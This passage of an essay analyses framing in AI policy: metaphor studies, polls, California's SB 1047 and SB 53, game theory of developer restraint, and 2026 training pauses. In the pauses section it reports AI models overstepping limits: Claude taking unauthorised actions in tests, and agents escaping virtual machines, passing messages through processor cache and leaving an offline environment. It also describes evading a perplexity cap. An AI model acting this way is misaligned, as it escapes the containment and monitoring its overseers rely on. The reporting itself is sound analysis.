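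Experiments may also understate the effects of the harshest language. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a 2017 review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors discourse analysts study tend to be more negative and extreme than those used in experiments. An experiment with mild metaphors about an invented city may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a speech that calls AI a demon.

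But strong prior loyalties can weaken the effect of framing. *Framing Effects* reports a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who saw arguments and party positions held more firmly to their existing party attachments, whichever side the arguments supported. Opinion on AI has so far divided less clearly along party lines. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, for example, have both backed a ban on superintelligence. Framing might therefore influence opinion on AI more than opinion on immigration for now, but its influence could shrink if the parties take opposite sides.

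### Experiments and surveys on AI

Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

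That is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry. Institutions could still get distracted, because a legislature's time is limited. A committee that holds six hearings on extinction has less time for hearings on wrongful arrests, even if every member cares about both. To test whether this happens, a researcher would have to count hearings, grants and staff.

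Other studies provide weaker evidence, showing that people's metaphors for AI correlate with their attitudes. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and analysed nearly 12,000 answers collected between May 2023 and August 2024. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, but their existing distrust could have led them to that metaphor. Cheng and colleagues also cite the crime research as evidence that metaphors can unconsciously change behaviour, although those experiments measured opinions about policy.

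*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It identifies three recurring debates, including whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. It also reports that people use frames to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news or explaining their work to relatives, which may be why frames persist even when experts find them crude. Anthis and colleagues expect these frames to "circumscribe our beliefs, values, and actions". Their interviews show how professionals think with frames, but testing that prediction would require comparing people who face similar choices with different frames.

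The vocabulary of AI safety has received less study. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, lists "guardrails" and "alignment" among the terms that still lack a proper metaphor analysis. It quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who asked whether guardrails would help on a dangerous path or whether it would be better to take a different one. The metaphor might hide that second option, because a legislator who asks only which guardrails to build has already accepted the path.

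An experiment on the race metaphor would be fairly simple to design. One group would read that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI, another that both countries are developing it, and a third that both face the same danger from it. All three would get the same facts about chips, models and spending, then say whether they supported a six-month delay for safety tests. The researcher should also ask whether they thought a delay was possible, because someone might want a delay but think it hopeless, and only the second question would show whether the wording changed what seemed feasible.

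### Polls on pausing and regulating AI

Opinion polls can differ on how much the public supports slowing AI down. After the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found 58 to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed. They suggested that their somewhat more neutral wording might explain the difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents in both cases, so the wording, if it mattered, mainly changed the size of their lead.

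Polls on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, differed far more. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found 59% in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state regulator, heavy fines for small start-ups and a risk that companies might leave the state. Its poll found 28% in favour and 46% against.

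The two polls used different samples, so wording may not account for the whole gap. Their questions also contained different claims about the bill. The Chamber's question suggested that the bill threatened small start-ups, although it applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million training a model, or $10 million adapting one. Someone who answered "oppose" may have reacted to that claim rather than to the question's tone. Changing the claim influences people in a different way from changing the emphasis, and critics can correct a misleading claim by checking it against the bill.

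A pollster can also combine positions that lead to different policies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would allow development once that proof exists. A politician could honestly cite it as evidence that most adults want more caution, but not that most want a permanent ban.

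A single poll percentage is a poor guide to what the public would accept. Most people have thought little about frontier AI, and a poll doesn't make them choose between a pause and something they would lose because of it. Polls would be more useful if they gave each random half of a sample a different wording, included the best argument against the proposal, and reported how much the answers changed.

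### Ministers and executives

Even a reliable effect on survey respondents might not apply to the people who make decisions. A minister hears companies, campaigners and civil servants describe the same bill in opposing ways, and Amsalem and Zoizner found that such competition weakens framing. Decision-makers also tend to know more about the subject, and Christmann and Göhring note that metaphors have less influence on people with prior knowledge or strong convictions. An executive who delays a model may lose customers and has months to reconsider, while a survey respondent answers within minutes with nothing at stake.

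Experience in office doesn't make people immune to framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with other citizens. The politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to common errors of judgement. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses, and they were more attached than other citizens to whichever policy was presented as the status quo.

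That second finding matters for release decisions because developers differ in whether they treat publication or controlled access as the status quo. If executives behave like the politicians in the study, calling an option "our usual practice" in a memo may influence the decision before anyone discusses the risk. The tasks were hypothetical, though, and politicians may be more careful when their own careers are at stake.

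A small group may also hear only one frame. If everyone at a company's release meeting calls a model "frontier-pushing", or everyone in a security agency calls it a "capability", other descriptions may never come up. Researchers can rarely observe such meetings, so they have to look for evidence the discussions left behind.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to look for causes in a single case. The researcher lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would leave, and checks which of that evidence exists. Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another.

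Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new phrase, such as "responsible pacing", contributed to a government decision, and then finds the phrase in the final official text. If the phrase contributed, the chance of finding it there might be 80%. If it contributed nothing, the chance might still be 60%, because officials like fashionable words and could have added it after deciding for other reasons. Finding the phrase therefore raises the probability that it contributed only from 50% to 57%, which is 80 ÷ (80 + 60).

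Suppose the researcher instead finds two drafts of the policy and sees that officials changed its substance just after the phrase reached them. Such evidence is rare even when a frame matters, because drafts get lost and people persuade each other in conversation. The chance of finding it might be 30% if the phrase contributed and 5% if it did not. This evidence alone would raise the probability that the phrase contributed from 50% to 86%. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

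| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the phrase contributed | Chance if it did not | Probability the phrase contributed, if found | Probability, if looked for and not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official text repeats the phrase | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| Officials changed the draft after the phrase arrived | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

The last column shows the probability after a failed search. If the official text doesn't contain the phrase, the probability falls from 50% to 33%. Failing to find a changed draft lowers it only to 42%, because such drafts are hard to find in any case. Finding both the phrase and a changed draft would raise it to 89% if the two were independent, but they often aren't, since the official who changed the draft may also have written the final text.

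Nobody can measure these likelihoods precisely, and a researcher who wants a particular answer can choose values that produce it. Estimating them is still useful because the researcher has to state how surprising the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were wrong.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which its supporters mostly presented as a way to prevent catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but he changed the duties as well as the framing, so the emphasis on transparency may not explain why the second bill succeeded.

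| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | A developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | A developer must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger |

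Newsom's stated reason for the veto doesn't fully explain why he rejected SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million. He may have accepted this focus in SB 53 because the duties were lighter, the bill had a different purpose, or politics had changed. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

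After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, and in July Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53, citing their report. This looks like the changed draft in the example, which raised the probability to 86%. But the experts supplied detailed recommendations as well as the word "transparency", and a legislator who wanted the governor's signature had good reason to follow those recommendations whatever they were called. The chance of such a change without any influence from the framing might therefore be 0.25 rather than 0.05. With that number, which is also invented, the probability rises only from 50% to 55%.

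The order of events also slightly favours the sceptic, because Wiener seems to have dropped the most contested duties before he made transparency the bill's main theme. Early in 2025, before the experts finished their report, SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. Wiener had already left out the ban on dangerous releases and the shutdown requirement.

However, the framing may have affected the outcome partly by shaping the duties. A drafter who sees the problem as secrecy will naturally write duties to disclose, while one who sees it as dangerous models will write limits on release. If so, a researcher who compared only bills with identical duties would miss this effect. Drafts and messages from Wiener's and Newsom's offices could show whether anyone chose the framing before the duties.

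On the evidence so far, SB 53's lighter duties are enough to explain why Newsom signed it, and the new framing may have helped. A bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's title would have tested the wording's effect much better, but Newsom never had to decide on one.

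## Whether "it cannot be stopped" is a fact or an assumption

In the debate over frontier AI, "it cannot be stopped" is among the phrases most likely to keep options from being considered. A legislator who believes it has no reason to ask for a draft bill, so nobody finds out whether the bill could have passed. The belief may be correct, in which case drafting the bill would have wasted time. Whether it is correct depends on what "cannot" means, and people use the word to make at least three different claims.

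Some people who say AI "cannot be stopped" mean that the technical means don't exist, because nobody could detect or prevent a forbidden training run. Others accept that the means exist but think any developer or country that stopped alone would lose by it, so none will. Still others mean that no legislature would pass the law and no group of governments would sign the treaty. Engineers can assess much of the technical claim. Assessing the claim about incentives requires evidence about what developers gain and lose, and what they expect from each other. The political claim depends on votes, which a single election can change.

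### Technical means and political majorities

The technical claim that AI cannot be stopped is weak for models that nobody has trained yet. Training a frontier model requires a large data centre full of scarce chips, and the company running the training can stop it. The claim is much stronger for weights that people have already downloaded. A limit agreed among several developers is the hard case, because each has to check that the others are keeping to it.

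The common limit on perplexity that Jakub Pachocki proposed in November shows how such checks can go wrong. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. If one model treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity on it is about 1.39. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its log-perplexity is 0.69 per token. A per-token limit would therefore stop one developer long before the other, even though their models are equally good. Measuring per character on the same text would remove this particular distortion.

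Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be well within the limit. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice, but enforcement would then require inspectors as well as a perplexity threshold. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down.

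People also confuse stopping AI development with controlling a model that already exists. A company that can't control its latest model can still decide not to train the next one, but someone could easily mistake the control problems Mills reported for further proof that AI is unstoppable.

The political claim rests mostly on the fact that no bill to halt frontier AI, including those from Sanders and Casar, has got far. IBTimes UK reports that after Mills's article appeared, Casar said the American people should hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year. Two Democrats are far from a majority. But a bill that never reaches a vote mainly shows what legislative leaders expect, not how many legislators would support it. Legislators form such expectations partly by listening to each other and to the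 witnesses they invite.

### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines what senators and witnesses told each other in six hearings on AI oversight, held by a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, coded the 15 hours of testimony in passages of about three lines, and looked for shared understandings of AI. Three kept recurring: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values.

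Claims about benefits tended to lose their caveats as people repeated them. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that the company's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called it a magnet in the future "pulling us forward".

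The appeal to American values made some kinds of regulation look foreign as well as difficult. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of Deep Media, contrasted China's state-driven approach and Europe's rights-driven one with America's market-driven one, and warned against copying China's rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself.

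William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had also said there was no way to put the genie back. Altman said his company could either release its work gradually so that society could adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. Leach observes that both options assume the company builds the technology. Blumenthal said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

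For Leach, Blumenthal's remark shows how a belief in inevitability can rule out a law before anyone debates it. This is partly convincing, because Blumenthal gave no argument that a pause would be a bad idea, and two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter asking for one. But this also means that the option had come up, with well-known supporters in the room, so it was hardly unthinkable. The gold rush comparison also points to incentives and a lack of policing, and a senator is one of the few people who can do something about the policing. Blumenthal tried to do so in September 2023, when he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced models should need a licence. Altman had suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing. Leach's statement that neither man was willing to consider limiting the companies' power is therefore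 too strong.

The study is also weaker on who influenced whom. Leach argues that industry representatives supplied these understandings and senators adopted them. Yet Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so the senator can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Both men probably knew the old cliché already. Leach quotes representative examples but doesn't count how often each idea came up or was challenged.

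The witness counts are also inconsistent. The methods section and the appendix give 21 witnesses, but the findings describe industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". This matters because Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the industry. In the appendix, eight of the 21 have the technology industry as their only affiliation. The total reaches 13 only if it includes people who also had another affiliation, such as Bengio, or had left the industry, such as the former OpenAI employee William Saunders.

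Leach finds it contradictory that companies call AI inevitable but also so fragile that regulation could stall it. The two claims are compatible if the speaker means that AI will arrive somewhere whatever Congress does, and that strict rules would only move it abroad. But that argument depends on what other countries would do, so it needs evidence about their choices.

### What the genie leaves out

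Dally was right that AI algorithms are widely published and that people can send software anywhere at the press of a button. But a developer also needs a data centre to train a frontier model, which can't be sent that way. Nvidia, Dally's employer, sells the chips used in these data centres, and the American government was already restricting exports of the best ones when he spoke.

The metaphor also presents many decisions as a single event that has already happened. Companies train one model after another, and for each model someone must approve the funding and start the training run.

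Booker describes AI as "exploding" globally without mentioning anyone who might be responsible. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) objects to talk of AI systems acting and deciding because it diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. "It cannot be stopped" can have the same effect. If a speaker says instead that a particular company will not stop, the obvious reply is to ask why.

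### A game between two developers

The usual answer is that the company's rivals would carry on. Katja Grace's games showed how the case for racing depends on the risk of disaster. A simpler game, with invented payoffs, shows how it also depends on what each developer expects the other to do. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

| This developer's choice | The rival restrains | The rival races |
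|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraining is therefore better when p is above 2/3. A developer who is 80% sure of its rival should restrain, and one who is 50% sure should race, although both want the same outcome. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If both developers believe that "it cannot be stopped", both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that the belief was correct.

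Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p on average, which is more than 4p for every value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A developer should race even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint, so a speech that makes both more trusting doesn't change what either should do.

Even in the stag hunt, a promise may not be enough. A developer who secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint falsely. An action that puts the developer at a disadvantage is more convincing. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki admits that publishing the company's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage, which he says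 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has confirmed. Such disclosure is some evidence that OpenAI wants a common limit, though the company gives up much less by disclosing than it would by stopping.

Enforcement can turn the dilemma back into a stag hunt. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but an inspector has an even chance of catching a developer who breaks an agreement while its rival keeps it. If being caught lowers the cheat's payoff by 4, racing alone is worth 3 on average, and each developer's best choice again depends on what it expects its rival to do. The problem of incentives is therefore connected to the technical problem of verification, because an agreement without inspectors does not change the payoffs.

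Repetition can also help. If the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each can see what the other did last time, a developer that cheats gains one unit now but loses two in every later round once its rival stops trusting it. With these payoffs, a developer loses overall by cheating if it values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. Repetition no longer helps if a single round might decide everything, as people who believe in a decisive lead expect.

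Adding more developers makes restraint harder. If four rivals decide independently and any one of them can spoil the result by racing, each must be about 90% likely to show restraint to give a 2/3 chance that all four do.

### Which game the developers are playing

The answer depends largely on what the rivals think racing alone would bring. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape everyone's control should value racing alone below mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt. Someone who expects it to give its owner the market, or military supremacy, should value racing alone above mutual restraint. If only one of two rivals values racing alone at 5, that rival will race whatever the other does. The other should then race too once it realises this, even if it would much rather stop.

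Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, is the clearest statement of how a developer sees the problem. It dropped the company's commitment to pause training when its safety measures fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Anthropic instead promised public roadmaps and risk reports, and it separated what it recommends to the whole industry from what it can do alone.

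The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan's condition is what a player in the stag hunt would say after losing confidence in its rivals. But a player in the prisoner's dilemma has good reason to say it too, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that it would race anyway. Calls for common limits are equally ambiguous, since a developer gains in both games when its rivals restrain themselves. An observer could tell the games apart only by seeing what a developer did when it was confident that its rivals had stopped, and no developer has yet been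 in that position.

### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, companies began to pause anyway. Most pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic's November delay affected pretraining, the earlier and longer stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
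|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Until each job met new security rules; many had not by 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that its models behave as intended |
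| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and high-risk training environments | Several weeks for most of the training; some environments were still paused on 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Frontier training | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October | A model found a way out of its offline environment |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | More time for security and alignment |
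| Anthropic, by 30 November | General release of new frontier models | No end date reported | To let safety measures keep up |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its customer products during the summer pauses. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the company's new monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

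Anthropic kept some restrictions after its pause. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) that the company resumed its outside tests under new rules and added a classifier that monitors for unauthorised internet access, blocks it and alerts a person.

OpenAI's September pause also led it to train its most capable models without internet access, which it intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company had set teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in the training environment, and they found ways to escape from virtual machines and to pass messages through the processor's cache, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet*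 (2026) describes. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian agency report, adds that the company expects to need further pauses as the technology develops.

Anthropic's November delay is different because, according to Dario Amodei, no actual or suspected incident caused it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company moved technical staff to security and alignment and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

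Anthropic announced its delay despite real pressure from shareholders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had gone public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and that he described the setbacks as costly. Shareholders therefore don't make every delay impossible, though they may make a long one much harder.

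### How far the pauses count against the claim

The pauses refute the crudest form of the claim. Companies can stop training a frontier model even while their rivals carry on. The game above would not have predicted this, since a developer that restrains alone gets nothing in either version. The most likely explanation is that the game's payoffs don't describe a pause of a few weeks. A company loses little of its lead in such a pause, and may avoid another break-in and the investigations and angry customers that would follow. It can therefore have selfish reasons to stop and repair its training environment.

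These pauses are much weaker evidence about whether companies could stop for a year, or whether all of them could stop. The pause that Blumenthal dismissed in 2023 was for at least six months and for all laboratories. No such pause has taken place, so his prediction has held up so far. The companies stopped at different times and mostly in response to their own problems, and Anthropic kept releasing models through much of the autumn. None of them is known to have paused on condition that another did the same.

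A pause must also be visible to reassure a rival. In a post on 23 October, OpenAI said it had restarted on 1 October, three weeks earlier. A competitor that wanted to match the pause would have struggled to know when it ended, let alone check that it was complete. Anthropic gave a planned end date when it announced its November delay, which is more useful to competitors. It had also agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

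When Amodei said in November that a pause is infeasible, he added in the same sentence that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If Anthropic could stop, then what he considers infeasible must be getting everyone else to stop as well. His promise also fits badly with the February policy, because if a lone pause leaves the world to the developers with the weakest protections, it would still do so after Anthropic had concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The promise is weaker than the pledge Anthropic dropped, because he specified no test that would trigger it and nobody outside the company who would decide.

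Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than anything the companies did in 2026. If it extends the delay even though a rival has just launched a better model, that would be good evidence that a company can hold back under competitive pressure. If it starts training on schedule, observers will learn less, since the company may have finished the work.

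## What discourse analysis cannot settle about technical evidence

Whether a company should extend a pause depends partly on how dangerous its next model would be, which nobody can find out by studying how people talk about it. Suppose an analyst shows that a developer calls every new model a historic danger, that newspapers repeat the phrase, and that the developer's shares rise each time. The next model could still be dangerous, and rejecting the developer's warning because of where it came from would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

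A person's motive for making a technical claim can be a good reason to check it, but the motive hardly matters once an expert has examined the evidence. Several of the scholars who developed the social study of science recognized this limit on what motives can show, and some built it into their methods.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

The sociologist David Bloor proposed in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that sociologists should explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same types of cause, a rule he called symmetry. If a sociologist explains a discredited theory by its supporters' funding and loyalties, she should look for funding and loyalties behind the accepted theory too. Bloor also allowed for non-social causes, so what researchers observed in the laboratory can be part of the explanation.

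This programme's symmetry principle rules out a common kind of attack on science, though many people have taken the programme itself as an attack. Funding may partly explain why a researcher at OpenAI expects superintelligence soon, and a university career among sceptical colleagues may partly explain why a critic doesn't. If both beliefs have social causes, finding such causes behind one of them can't show that it is false. In an interview with Briatte (2007), Bloor stressed that the programme would have been very different if the people involved had been anti-scientific. David Edge, who made the appointments, had trained as a radio astronomer.

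The sociologist Steve Woolgar objected in 1981 that users of this approach treated scientific knowledge as something people construct, but treated the interests that supposedly shaped it as plain facts. In 1985 he and Dorothy Pawluch found the same habit in research on social problems and named it "ontological gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party. Sociologists had argued, for example, that marijuana had stayed the same for years while attitudes to it changed, so the attitudes must have social causes. The argument depends on marijuana having stayed the same, which the sociologists asserted without asking how anyone knew it.

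*The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes one remedy, in which the researcher takes no position on whether any party's claims are true. Woolgar still favours this agnosticism and denies that it is an easy way to avoid taking sides. It may well help a researcher notice neglected possibilities. But a minister can't stay agnostic for long, because leaving a model on sale is also a decision. A less demanding rule would let analysts rely on technical facts, provided they say which ones and support them to the standard they would expect of an opponent.

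In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) advised readers to ask what a writer believes is constructed. People usually call something socially constructed when others take it for granted, and they mean that it need not have existed or need not be as it is. Many add that it is bad, and some that everyone would be better off without it. Someone could accept all of this about the AI industry and still think that its models are powerful.

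One of Ian Hacking's examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the category "woman refugee", which laws, officials and activists created, and not about the obvious fact that the women fled because of events in their own countries. The category has serious consequences, since Canada may deport a woman who falls outside it.

"Frontier model" is a similar category. European legislators set the threshold at 10^25 training operations and Californian legislators set it at 10^26, and both could have chosen a different number. The threshold determines which companies have legal duties, and a developer might design a model to stay just below it. But changing the threshold wouldn't change how many flaws a given model can find in an operating system. Someone who says that AI risk is socially constructed may therefore have good evidence about how the category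 was defined but no evidence about what the model can do.

Hacking also discusses "unmasking", a term he takes from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. Unmasking an idea means exposing the purpose it serves so that it loses its authority, and Hacking notes that this "does not seek to refute ideas". Much criticism of AI companies is unmasking. It can give people good reason to stop relying on a company's word, but showing that the company is wrong takes other evidence.

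### Distrust of facts and trust in experts

Bruno Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty lies behind established scientific facts. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he worried that others had learned to do the same. The Republican strategist Frank Luntz had advised his party to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming, even though he apparently admitted that the scientific debate was closing against them. Latour feared that the greater danger now came from "an excessive distrust of good matters of fact". He also saw an uncomfortable resemblance between conspiracy theories and popular versions of social critique, because both begin by disbelieving what people say and then appeal to hidden powers.

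An AI company that wanted to avoid a safety rule could use Luntz's advice. Since every test has limitations, the company could respond to each alarming result by pointing to them. The company's critics could use the advice equally well by dismissing the same result as hype.

*Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, a later reply from discourse research, presents Latour as declaring the end of critique and argues for precise empirical work. But Latour had written that he wasn't giving up constructivism and that critics should get closer to facts, so the two positions are more alike than the reply suggests. For someone studying the AI debate, getting closer to facts would mean reading about how a test worked before explaining why people believe its result.

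Most people can't judge such a test for themselves, so they also have to decide whom to trust. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that governments shouldn't leave technical decisions to certified scientists alone. They argue that who else takes part should depend on expertise, which they consider real. Some people have it through experience, with or without a degree, but most people don't. Depending on the case, this can support more public involvement or less.

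The volunteers who maintain OpenBSD are probably better judges of a reported flaw in it than most professors of computer science. Few legislators or discourse analysts could judge the flaw at all. But Collins and Evans separate expertise from political rights, so in their view all of these people have the same right as other citizens to say how much risk they will accept. They also point out that politicians often have to act before scientists agree, and before it is clear which experts are right.

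Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised analyses of expertise that start from "core-sets", the small groups of scientists who work directly on a disputed question. Starting there is awkward for frontier AI, because many of the people who have tested an unreleased model work for the company that wants to sell it. Outside testers such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are therefore valuable for their independence as well as their skill.

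### The premise that models only copy

Leach's study of the Senate hearings contains a clear case of ontological gerrymandering, because she examines the senators' beliefs about AI as products of industry influence but presents her own as background. In her background section she writes that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy", and that however large they become, they only predict. She takes this from critics such as Emily Bender, whose 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots", and she agrees with Bender that the technology will never live up to its hype. But "parrot" is a metaphor, just like "genie", and by using the word "(mis)understandings" in her title, Leach assumes that she already knows which beliefs are mistaken.

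A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the next token. Developers then use reinforcement learning to change those probabilities, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. But we can't judge how good a system's output will be just from knowing that it works by prediction. For example, a model has to get the mathematics right to predict the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written down.

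The claim that models copy is easier to test. If they could only reproduce existing work, they shouldn't be able to find things that nobody had recorded. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years, and the maintainers fixed it. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and a valid proof can still be unimportant, but who profits from a proof doesn't affect whether it passes Lean's check.

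A defender of the premise could say that the model only recombined known techniques, which is probably true of many of the manuscripts and of much human research. But if "copying" includes combining old techniques to find a new flaw or prove a new theorem, a system that only copies can be very capable, and the premise gives no reason to call the industry's promises empty.

Leach is still right that models sometimes get simple questions wrong. Whether they "know" or "understand" anything depends on what those words mean, and none of these results settles that question. The answer often makes little difference to policy, because an attack on a water company would do the same damage whether or not the model behind it understood what it was attacking.

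Most of her findings don't depend on the premise. Anyone can check in the transcripts that Blumenthal repeated Altman's claim about curing cancer without its caveat. Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause and the appeals to American values can be checked there too. Her complaint that witnesses offered little evidence also holds, since Stuart Russell gave his estimate of $14 quadrillion without explaining at the hearing how he had reached it. Her objections about energy use and personal data would apply whether a model was brilliant or only a parrot.

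The premise is a bigger problem when she has to distinguish real capabilities from promised ones. She quotes Senator Dick Durbin's remark that a website sketched on a napkin could become working code as a parallel to Blumenthal's remark about curing cancer. But OpenAI had shown GPT-4 turning a hand-drawn sketch into a working website two months before that hearing, whereas Blumenthal was repeating a hope. An analyst who already believes all such claims are hype has little reason to separate the two, although the difference matters to her argument that senators treated speculation as fact.

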